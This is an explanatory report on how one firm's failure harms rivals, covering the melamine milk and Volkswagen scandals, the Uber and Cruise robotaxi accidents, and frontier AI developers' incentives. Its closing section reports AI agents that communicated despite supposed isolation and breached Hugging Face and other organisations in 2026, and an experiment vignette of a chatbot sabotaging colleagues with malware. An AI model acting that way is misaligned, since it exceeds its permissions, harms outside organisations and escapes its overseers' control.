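In 2024 the Biden administration also required offshore companies with weak finances to provide an estimated $6.9 billion in new guarantees to cover the cost of plugging old wells and removing platforms. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rewrite this rule, arguing that it tied up money companies could spend on drilling.

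The guarantees cover dismantling but not blowouts. Congress has never adopted the commission's proposal to raise the liability cap significantly. Regulators have adjusted the cap for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023, less than 0.3% of what Macondo cost BP.

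## Harm to blameless firms: Chinese milk in 2008 and German cars in 2015

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, American consumers blamed BP but not Shell. After scandals in two other industries, customers distinguished less between the firms at fault and their competitors. When inspectors found an industrial chemical in Chinese milk in 2008, foreign buyers also turned away from dairy companies that nobody had caught. When Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, Americans bought fewer BMWs and Mercedes than they otherwise would have.

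Both scandals came from deliberate cheating rather than accidents. But it was clear which firms had been caught, and buyers could easily choose another product, so researchers could estimate what the other firms in the suspect group lost by comparing them with sellers outside it.

### Melamine in Chinese milk

Melamine, a chemical used to make plastics, contains a lot of nitrogen, and the standard test for protein in milk measures nitrogen. A dealer who had watered down his milk could therefore add melamine to make it pass. Babies who drank the milk developed kidney stones. Six died and hundreds of thousands fell ill, according to the South China Morning Post. About 52,000 children went to hospital.

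The scandal broke in September 2008 at Sanlu, one of China's largest makers of infant formula. Inspectors then tested formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them. Much of the contamination seems to have happened at collection stations, which bought milk from small farmers and sold it to processors. Many processors relied on these stations, so consumers had some reason to suspect companies that had not been caught.

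### What other exporters lost

In *Collective Reputation in Trade*, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022) combined Chinese customs records from 2000 to 2013 with the inspectors' lists. The lists divided dairy exporters into firms with contaminated products, firms that had passed inspection and uninspected firms. The comparison group was uninspected firms selling types of dairy product in which inspectors had found no melamine.

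In the working paper that preceded the article, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019) estimate that contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to this group. The loss at uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, or about 54%. If ten exporters were the same size and inspectors found contamination at two of them, roughly the proportion among formula makers, the other eight would bear 72% of the total loss.

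These percentages are rough because most firms exported nothing of a given product in most years, and the estimates are sensitive to how researchers treat those zeros. On a simpler measure, the chance that a firm exported a product at all in a given year fell by about 15 percentage points for contaminated firms and 6 points for uncontaminated ones. When Bai and colleagues allowed for changes in demand for dairy products in the countries each firm usually sold to, the spillover shrank to about 40%, and the contaminated firms' own loss shrank to about 50% and was no longer statistically significant.

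The comparison group may also have lost sales, in which case these figures understate the damage. Bai and colleagues therefore compared dairy exports with those of other Chinese industries. By one method, dairy exports fell by 68% in total and by 50% excluding contaminated products. By another, the falls were 71% and 74%. All of these estimates point to a large spillover, but only the first method suggests that exports of uncontaminated products fell less.

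Foreign bans on Chinese dairy products caused some of the damage. The countries and territories that imposed them had bought just over a third of China's dairy exports before the scandal, and the European Union kept its ban until 2015. But the spillover was at least as large in places that imposed no ban, so customers there must have chosen to buy less.

### Did passing an inspection help?

Exporters that had passed a government inspection did no better than uninspected ones. Foreign buyers may not have known the results or believed them. The Chinese government had little credibility as an inspector at the time. Since 2000 it had exempted some companies' products, including Sanlu's, from inspection to spare good producers repeated tests. Dairy Foods reported that the government abolished these exemptions within days of the scandal.

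The finding is tentative because inspectors tested so few exporters. In the second round, they tested only 8 of the 204 in the data, so even a fairly large benefit from passing would have been hard to detect. Chinese parents still had some faith in official labels. Soon after the scandal, a survey of 1,228 mothers found that they still preferred formula brands that had held the exemption.

A suggestion from Fleckinger and colleagues' model was to use inspections to identify careful firms before an accident. The milk scandal shows a difficulty with this, since a certificate does little for a careful firm if buyers no longer trust its issuer.

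Knowing which firms were guilty may have helped more. Chinese news reports usually listed every contaminated firm, while foreign reports usually did not. For different places, Bai and colleagues compared how often people searched Google for "Sanlu" with how often they searched for the milk scandal in general. In places where searches for the company were relatively common, such as Hong Kong and Japan, the spillover was about 15% and could have been due to chance. Where they were less common, as in the United States and Britain, it was about 41%. The gap fits with people sparing innocent firms when they know which firms are guilty, but the estimate is too imprecise to prove this.

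New exporters, which had little record of their own, also suffered more than established ones, as Tirole's theory would predict.

### German cars in the United States

In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

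Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated how much the scandal cost the other German carmakers in the United States. They compared changes in German and non-German manufacturers' sales and modelled how much buyers valued each car. The scandal lowered buyers' valuation of the other German makers' vehicles by $2,057 on average, and these makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without it.

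The sales figure is hard to believe. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and its sister brand Smart together sold about 700,000 vehicles in the United States in 2015 and 660,000 in 2016. If the scandal had cut their 2016 sales by 34.6%, they would have sold about a million without it, 45% more than in 2015, in a market that barely grew. Even the Volkswagen brand's sales fell only about 8% in 2016.

In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated a much smaller loss for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart of about 105,000 sales, worth $5.2 billion. If they lost those sales over a year, the scandal reduced their sales by about 14%, which is easier to reconcile with the number of cars they actually sold.

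Bachmann and colleagues found that most of the other German carmakers' loss came from damage to the reputation they shared with Volkswagen. Some customers also switched away from diesels, which hurt these firms, and some switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which helped them. The models on sale support this finding, because diesels were a small part of BMW's and Mercedes's American sales, and Smart sold no diesels there.

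Non-German carmakers presumably gained. Americans bought a record number of vehicles in 2015 and slightly more in 2016, so people who avoided German cars were evidently buying others. But non-German carmakers sold about 16 million vehicles a year in the United States. Gaining all 105,000 sales that German carmakers lost would have raised that total by less than 1%, too little for most of them to notice.

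Not all the other German makers were blameless. In 2020 Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by American authorities that about 250,000 of its diesel vehicles also contained undisclosed software that weakened their pollution controls. Buyers therefore had some reason to distrust Mercedes diesels in 2015. But the losses seem too large to have come from diesels alone, so buyers probably also avoided petrol cars, which had nothing to do with the fraud.

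### Country, product or technology?

Companies that advertise their nationality encourage buyers to judge them by it. Volkswagen's American advertisements had praised "the power of German engineering". Bachmann, Ehrlich and Fan note in INSEAD Knowledge that chambers of commerce often market a country's companies together, and they warn that ignoring the risks of such alliances could be costly.

The type of product mattered as well as nationality. Foreign buyers avoided Chinese milk, but Bai and colleagues found no significant fall in China's non-dairy food exports compared with other Chinese industries.

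Reports from the time seemed to show wider damage, but trade was also slowing around the world during the financial crisis. According to The Pig Site's *Milk Crisis Spills Out on All Food Sectors* (2008), growth in farm exports from the port of Qingdao fell from a monthly average of 15% earlier in 2008 to 1.9% in October, the month after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Bai and colleagues' comparison is more reliable because the crisis hit other Chinese exporters too.

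Consumers in China judged brands by whether they were domestic or foreign. Parents bought so much imported formula that in 2013 Hong Kong limited travellers leaving the territory to two tins each.

European car buyers turned against diesel cars in general. Diesels fell from about half of new cars in western Europe in 2015 to just over a third in 2018, which hurt French manufacturers as well as German ones. Cities' plans to restrict diesels caused some of the fall. In the United States, few people drove diesel cars, so avoiding German makes was a more obvious response.

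People therefore seem to avoid the most visible category they associate with the danger, if they have an alternative outside it. For American drivers after Macondo, that category was the BP brand. A shared reputation may cover only part of an industry, and it may extend to companies in other industries that use the same technology.

### Tracing milk back to the farm

If a group suffers because nobody knows which member was at fault, one remedy is to make each product traceable to its producer. Suppose a collection station mixes milk from 100 farms, and one farmer could earn an extra $20,000 by watering down his milk and adding melamine. If someone discovers the contamination, the farms lose a total of $1 million in sales, or $10,000 each if the loss is divided equally. The farmer would therefore profit from cheating even if he were sure that someone would discover the contamination.

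If the station kept a labelled sample from every farm, it could make the culprit bear the whole $1 million. But that would deter him only if discovery were likely enough. With a 1% chance, his expected loss would still be $10,000, so tracing works best alongside regular testing. The threat would also deter him less if he couldn't afford to pay the $1 million.

A less obvious drawback of tracing is that a processor able to pass the blame to a farm has less reason to test the milk itself, and other farmers have less reason to report a neighbour whose cheating no longer harms them. Responsible Care had a similar drawback in the chemical industry. Protecting innocent firms is fairer to them, but it makes the product safer only if it strengthens the culprit's incentive to take care more than it weakens everyone else's.

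The milk scandal gives indirect support for clearer supply chains. Bai and colleagues found that supply chain structure affected spillovers most where processors bought from many scattered suppliers they did not own. But their evidence covers which firms lost exports, so it does not show whether traceable milk was safer.

### Did companies become more careful?

There is much less evidence about safety investment than about spillovers. Bai and colleagues measured exports, and Bachmann and colleagues measured car sales. Neither result shows whether companies had spent too little on testing before the scandals or spent more afterwards.

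Most of the evidence from China after the scandal is about what the government did. It closed collection stations that failed inspection and banned unqualified milk buyers. In 2010 it lowered the minimum protein content for raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%, which made it easier for farmers to meet the standard without cheating but did not make the milk more nutritious. These changes may have made milk safer, but they applied to every producer, so there is no comparison group to show how much they helped or what companies would have done on their own.

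The example of Shanghai Panda Dairy suggests that some companies would have done very little. It was one of the 22 companies whose formula contained melamine in 2008, and the authorities closed it at the end of 2009 after finding melamine in its products again. Losing its reputation had not made it careful, though one company is weak evidence about the rest.

European regulators found more direct evidence about investment in the car industry. In 2021 the European Commission ruled that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement, although they had the technology to exceed it. The companies were cooperating to hold spending down, not free-riding. Most people who breathe a car's exhaust did not buy the car, so carmakers could come closer to the industry benchmark while falling further below the social one.

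### Fraud and honest mistakes

People may assign blame differently when a company has cheated. According to Zhang (2021), research on how stigma spreads within an industry has mostly focused on how similar firms appear. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Managing an Industrial Stigma Spillover*, examines the role of moral emotions instead.

Fraud could spread blame less widely than an accident, because customers may blame only a few dishonest people, whereas an explosion can reveal a hazard in equipment that every company uses. But fraud could also spread blame more widely if customers think that rivals faced the same temptation. Any milk dealer could fool the protein test, and every maker of diesel cars had to meet the same strict limits. Fraud also makes companies' assurances less believable, which may be one reason passing an inspection helped Chinese exporters so little. If so, blameless firms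 might recover faster after an accident than they did after the milk scandal.

An honest mistake by one firm can hurt a whole country's producers. In August 2013 Fonterra, New Zealand's largest dairy company, warned that some of its whey protein might contain bacteria that cause botulism, and blamed a dirty pipe. The South China Morning Post reported that the scare had put Chinese consumers off New Zealand milk powder in general, but that they would probably not avoid it for long because they trusted Chinese milk even less. Later tests showed that the bacteria were harmless. Nobody had fallen ill, so consumers had much less reason for lasting distrust than they did in 2008.

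## Self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents

Two accidents provide evidence on whether one self-driving car company's failure harms the rest. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of the accident.

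### The precautions Uber left out

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down, and phone records showed that she had been streaming a television show. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, gives the employee's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

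The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

Uber had not used several precautions that were already available. The Volvo it had modified came with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

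In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings, even though 18 operators had been caught on them breaking the phone rules in less than a year. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put the second employee back and limited its cars to 25 mph instead of 45. It changed its radars' frequency so that they wouldn't interfere with Volvo's automatic braking, and left that braking on. It also added a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road. Uber could probably have afforded most of these measures before anyone died, so their absence is unusually direct evidence that it under-invested in safety.

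But free-riding is an unlikely reason for it. Suppose a second employee in each of Uber's 40 Tempe cars, on two shifts a day, cost $60,000 a year per person, or $4.8 million in total. If a fatal crash would cost Uber $1 billion, reducing the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point would justify the expense. Uber had a lot to lose. After the crash, it closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*), and it sold its self-driving division in 2020. Its managers seem to have underestimated the risk in their hurry to test more cars, and Arizona did not require them to submit a safety plan.

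### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise briefed officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw a video that ended before the car moved again and learned about the dragging only from another agency, according to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

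The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with another California regulator. By the time of the briefings, Cruise had told more than 100 employees about the dragging. The firm concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video but that poor internet connections had interrupted it. It also concluded that staff had not described the dragging aloud to the department. Reporters saw only a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

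The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that GM was also a client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The law firm also did not interview the regulators. Its conclusion now looks generous, because Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the federal government a false record with intent to influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

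Concern for its reputation seems to have made Cruise less open. Early news reports left out the human driver who had hit the woman first, and Cruise executives concentrated on correcting those reports. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". TEPCO had been similarly reluctant to admit a danger before the Fukushima disaster.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Both were trivial compared with the loss of its business. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reports. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on them. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was not the only reason.

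### Did other companies suffer?

Several companies slowed down after Herzberg's death, though BMW carried on as before. Toyota paused some of its tests, saying that the accident might affect its test drivers emotionally, according to Transport Topics' *Toyota Pauses Robot-Car Program Citing Drivers' Emotional Toll*. The chipmaker Nvidia stopped testing on public roads, although its self-driving system was not in Uber's car, as Ryan Smith (2018) reports in *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing*. It wanted to see what it could learn from the investigation. Boston officials asked a smaller company, nuTonomy, to suspend its tests, and a Hyundai executive promised more caution, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*.

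These pauses delayed rivals' work, but the rivals may have stopped to check their own cars as a precaution, rather than because a competitor's accident had damaged their reputations. Arizona's governor suspended only Uber, and by the end of 2018 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was charging passengers for rides in the same metropolitan area.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures below come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, Automotive Fleet and FI Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

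| Survey | Drivers who were afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber accident | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise accident | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise accident | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The ten-point rise in 2018 is probably real, since The Detroit Bureau gives the April poll's margin of error as four points. But *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths*, in Transport Topics, reports that a driver also died in March 2018 in a Tesla using its "Autopilot" driver-assistance system, so we cannot attribute the whole rise to the Uber accident. Fear was also higher in early 2017, before either death.

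Fear did not rise similarly after the Cruise accident. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 came before it, and fear then fell slightly. These surveys ask about self-driving cars in general, so they don't show whether people distinguished between Cruise and Waymo. In AAA's 2025 survey, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, according to eDriving. A company operating in a few cities can find plenty of customers among the rest.

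It is hard to tell from Alphabet's share price whether Cruise's suspension hurt Waymo, because Waymo is a small part of Alphabet. If Waymo was worth $30 billion in October 2023 and lost a tenth of its value when California suspended Cruise, the shares of Alphabet, which was worth about $1.7 trillion, would have fallen by less than 0.2%. They fell by more than 9% the next day, but that was because Alphabet had just reported disappointing revenue from cloud computing.

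### Why Waymo could keep expanding

California gives each company its own permit, so it could stop Cruise's cars without stopping Waymo's. On the day of Cruise's suspension, San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's call to reverse the expansion of all autonomous vehicle services. The state did not reverse it, and in March 2024 it allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles. By contrast, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the federal government stopped every company's deepwater exploration.

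Cruise's lack of candour may have protected Waymo. If Cruise had immediately disclosed that its software had failed, people would have asked whether Waymo's cars might also drag someone. Hiding the failure suggested a problem with Cruise's managers, which gave people less reason to distrust other companies.

Waymo could also point to its own record. Two months after the accident, its researchers reported that its driverless cars had been in about three crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles, where human drivers would have been in about 20. Waymo's employees did this research, but outsiders could check part of it against crash reports the company had to file.

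Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to report what happened before, during and after a crash. Reporting had previously depended far more on companies' goodwill. The NTSB found in 2019 that only 16 developers had given NHTSA a voluntary safety report, although 62 had permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of them.

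Mandatory reports work only if somebody checks them. Two of Cruise's reports left out the dragging, which NHTSA discovered from a video it had requested. Cruise later added details to its reports on four other crashes.

A crash count also means little without mileage. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five in a million miles. NHTSA's crash-reporting rule does not require every company to report its mileage, though the agency made Cruise do so as part of the company's penalty.

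Even with good data, outsiders can compare companies only on fairly common events. Cruise said that its cars had driven more than five million miles before the accident. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths, on average, over five million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore be almost no evidence that Cruise's cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

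### Waymo's own incidents

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But that autumn NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix their software. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact.

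Waymo's problems may matter more to its rivals than Cruise's did, because many people now equate self-driving cars with Waymo. A newer competitor will find it hard to prove that its cars are safer, because it has driven far fewer miles. It also may not want its safety record compared closely with Waymo's. In 2025, NHTSA's public data left out the descriptions of crashes involving Tesla's automated cars because Tesla had claimed they were confidential. That year the agency also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

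### Did sharing a reputation make companies more careful?

The clearest increase in safety investment was at Uber, which lost far more from its accident than its rivals did. The rivals' pauses suggest that they became more cautious too. According to Claims Journal (2018), analysts at Bloomberg New Energy Finance thought the accidents had exposed the danger of rushing to market. But the companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so we do not know whether the caution lasted.

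Some new rules applied to companies that had done nothing wrong. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Developers had to train their operators and explain how they would deal with fatigue and inattention. Arizona still had no proper safety review for test cars more than a year after Herzberg's death. A California law now lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, police could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

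Companies should have little incentive to free-ride in an industry where the company at fault loses most of its business and its main rival keeps growing. Yet Uber neglected basic precautions, and Cruise put its permit at risk by failing to describe an accident clearly. Making a company bear the consequences of its own failures is evidently not enough to prevent such conduct when its managers misjudge the danger or think they can control how an accident is reported.

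Each of these accidents harmed one person, so we can't infer from them how the public would treat Waymo after a catastrophe at a competitor. Ho and colleagues found that an airline's rivals gained after small crashes and lost after large ones, and some experiments suggest that people judge all AI systems by the failure of one. A faulty update could make thousands of self-driving cars crash on the same day. Regulators might then have to stop every company's cars until they knew whether other companies' cars could fail in the same way.

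## Frontier AI: the missing precedent and the incidents of 2026

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Cristian Trout argued in December 2025 that these developers share a reputation much as nuclear operators do, and so spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. No catastrophe has tested his argument, but several smaller incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how customers, investors and governments react.

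### Why one disaster might hurt every developer

Trout argues that customers have little way of telling which AI developer is most likely to cause a catastrophe. People who use a chatbot every day soon learn how reliable it is, and published tests compare how often different models invent facts. But businesses find it much harder to foresee what might go wrong if they use a model throughout their operations. Insurers have begun to cover losses from AI mistakes, which gives them a reason to check a model's quality, but their policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents.

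The next premise is that a catastrophe at one developer would damage them all. Trout expects the news coverage to be heavy and the public to be pessimistic about AI already. In the worst case, the industry would shrink or collapse, and people would lose the benefits of AI for a generation. A developer that cuts corners would keep the savings, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on its competitors, so each developer has a reason to free-ride.

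That conclusion assumes that the developer at fault bears only a small share of the loss. The developer would have much less reason to free-ride if people singled it out, as customers did with BP and regulators did with Cruise.

Trout draws his evidence mainly from nuclear power. He mentions the fall in demand for flights after crashes but leaves it aside for lack of space. Nuclear power suits his argument unusually well, because households cannot switch to a safer reactor and governments can shut a whole country's plants. Business customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, so a developer might gain from a rival's accident if customers still trusted AI in general.

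### Other reasons to spend too little

Developers might neglect safety even if each had a completely separate reputation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that competition could lead companies to neglect it. Careful testing takes money and delays release, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to release a new kind of system gains a lasting lead. Askell and her colleagues accepted that the first company might not gain one, since later entrants can learn from its research and mistakes.

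Some developers describe this pressure openly. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

Safety research can also benefit competitors, who can often copy a better method of controlling models without paying for the research behind it. Trout thinks this leads developers to neglect exploratory research in particular, because it is expensive and may produce nothing they can sell.

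Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar problem between a developer and its customers. Several competing firms, such as travel agencies, use one developer's model to serve their own customers. Each firm's cost per sale is

cost = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is what the cost would be with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable losses, and β is how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve the avoidable losses.

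A travel agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes business from other agencies. Competition therefore generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The chatbots' developer may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of the gain. For example, it would not spend $10 million on training that saved its customers $15 million if it could raise its fees by only $8 million.

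Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and in its main version the developer suffers no direct damage to its reputation. The developer in the model can still under-invest in safety, for reasons unrelated to how the public judges the industry. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise investment but reduce profits, and that a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

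### The unilateralist's curse

Trout's second argument applies even to developers that care only about the public good. It comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. If each follows their own judgment, somebody will act more often than is best, because one overly optimistic person is enough.

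Suppose that releasing a certain model would be disastrous, and that each developer able to build it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of developers. The chance is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, so adding developers would increase the danger less. But asking another developer for a second opinion would also be less useful.

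*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much. Trout applies the auction problem to AI and argues that the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest probably underestimates their risks the most, and that it cannot correct its estimate through experience if catastrophes are rare.

Unlike free-riding, the curse can arise even when no one else bears the cost. Trout imagines a startup founder who is happy to lose money, believes he has made a superhuman AI safe, and releases it despite warnings. A larger fine would not stop him, because he is sure that nothing will go wrong. Someone else needs to check his judgment and, if necessary, stop him.

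Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. If the five developers released a model only when a majority of them thought it safe, the chance of releasing the disastrous one would fall from 23% to about 0.1%.

Such a rule can also block good ideas. If release required all five to agree, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial model, they would block it 23% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. The case for the principle is stronger where a mistaken release would be irreversible, because developers can still release a good model after a delay.

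### What "no precedent" means

Trout concedes that no severe AI accident "has yet occurred, so empirical evidence is lacking." We therefore do not know whether customers would avoid only the developer at fault or every AI company, or whether governments would stop one model or all of them.

Frontier AI also has no accident frequencies from which to estimate risk. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety in any industry, and weaker in AI because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. An airline that flies the same aircraft for ten years learns something about next year's risk, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years.

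Finally, developers do not publish comparable yearly figures for what they spend on preventing catastrophes. Such figures would be hard to produce because the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which makes the models better at following instructions and less likely to give harmful advice. A company could count the whole cost as safety spending or none of it. Without comparable figures over time, researchers cannot tell whether developers spend less when they share a reputation with more competitors, or more after an accident.

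### Do people judge all AI by one system?

Experiments offer some evidence on how people might react to an AI failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on AI in government, including systems that allocate benefits. Participants generalised from an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from a person's failure to other people.

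In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether the same happens when an AI system behaves immorally. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant in an office. The assistant either followed normal procedure or disrupted colleagues' work by installing malicious software to give itself an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and assistants of the same kind in general were to do various immoral things.

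| Assistant in the story | Rating of that assistant | Rating of all such assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, normal behaviour | 2.63 | 2.74 |
| Chatbot, sabotage | 4.53 | 3.93 |
| Human, normal behaviour | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Human, sabotage | 5.30 | 3.49 |

Sabotage by one chatbot raised the rating of chatbots in general by 1.19 points, 63% of the increase for the chatbot itself. Sabotage by one human assistant raised the rating of the group by 0.82 points, 31% of the increase for the individual. The experiment therefore shows a spillover for both kinds of assistant. The percentages suggest that people generalise more from chatbots, but the difference between 1.19 and 0.82 points was not statistically significant.

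The second experiment, with 684 participants, made the individual less typical of the group. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. The AI's sabotage still damaged opinions of all AIs, but the human's sabotage did not damage opinions of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans because they see AIs as outsiders.

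These results support Trout's second premise, but they do not show that a developer would lose customers because of a rival's accident. Participants in Manoli and colleagues' experiments read about an unbranded assistant and did not choose between competing products. American drivers blamed BP but not Shell when BP's name was in the news for months, and a familiar brand such as ChatGPT might attract blame in the same way. The story participants read described deliberate sabotage, which people may judge differently from an accident. Participants also gave their ratings immediately, whereas travellers' fear of the DC-10 largely faded within two months.

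### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, without a person directing each step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents had communicated although they were supposedly isolated, and that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack.

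At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta later said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

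Customers do not seem to have abandoned OpenAI. In mid-August, The Business Times reported annualized revenue of more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). The two figures may not be comparable, and sales might have grown faster without the breach, but they give no sign of a boycott of OpenAI, let alone of the whole industry.

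Investors also seem willing to pay more for OpenAI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) that the company was seeking funding at a valuation well above March's $852 billion. The higher valuation was only OpenAI's target. The months between the two figures also included new products as well as the breach, so comparing them cannot isolate investors' reaction to news of the breach as an event study can.

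To measure a change in public trust, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after July, much as the American Automobile Association did with self-driving cars. Even then, a poll could not easily separate the effects of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened so close together.

### Were regulators and rivals reacting to the breach?

An official confirmed in September that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The inquiry therefore cannot be a spillover caused by that disclosure, though the disclosure may have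 affected what the investigators went on to ask.

A Senate inquiry into the breach concerned only OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The government had not imposed anything like the drilling ban that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

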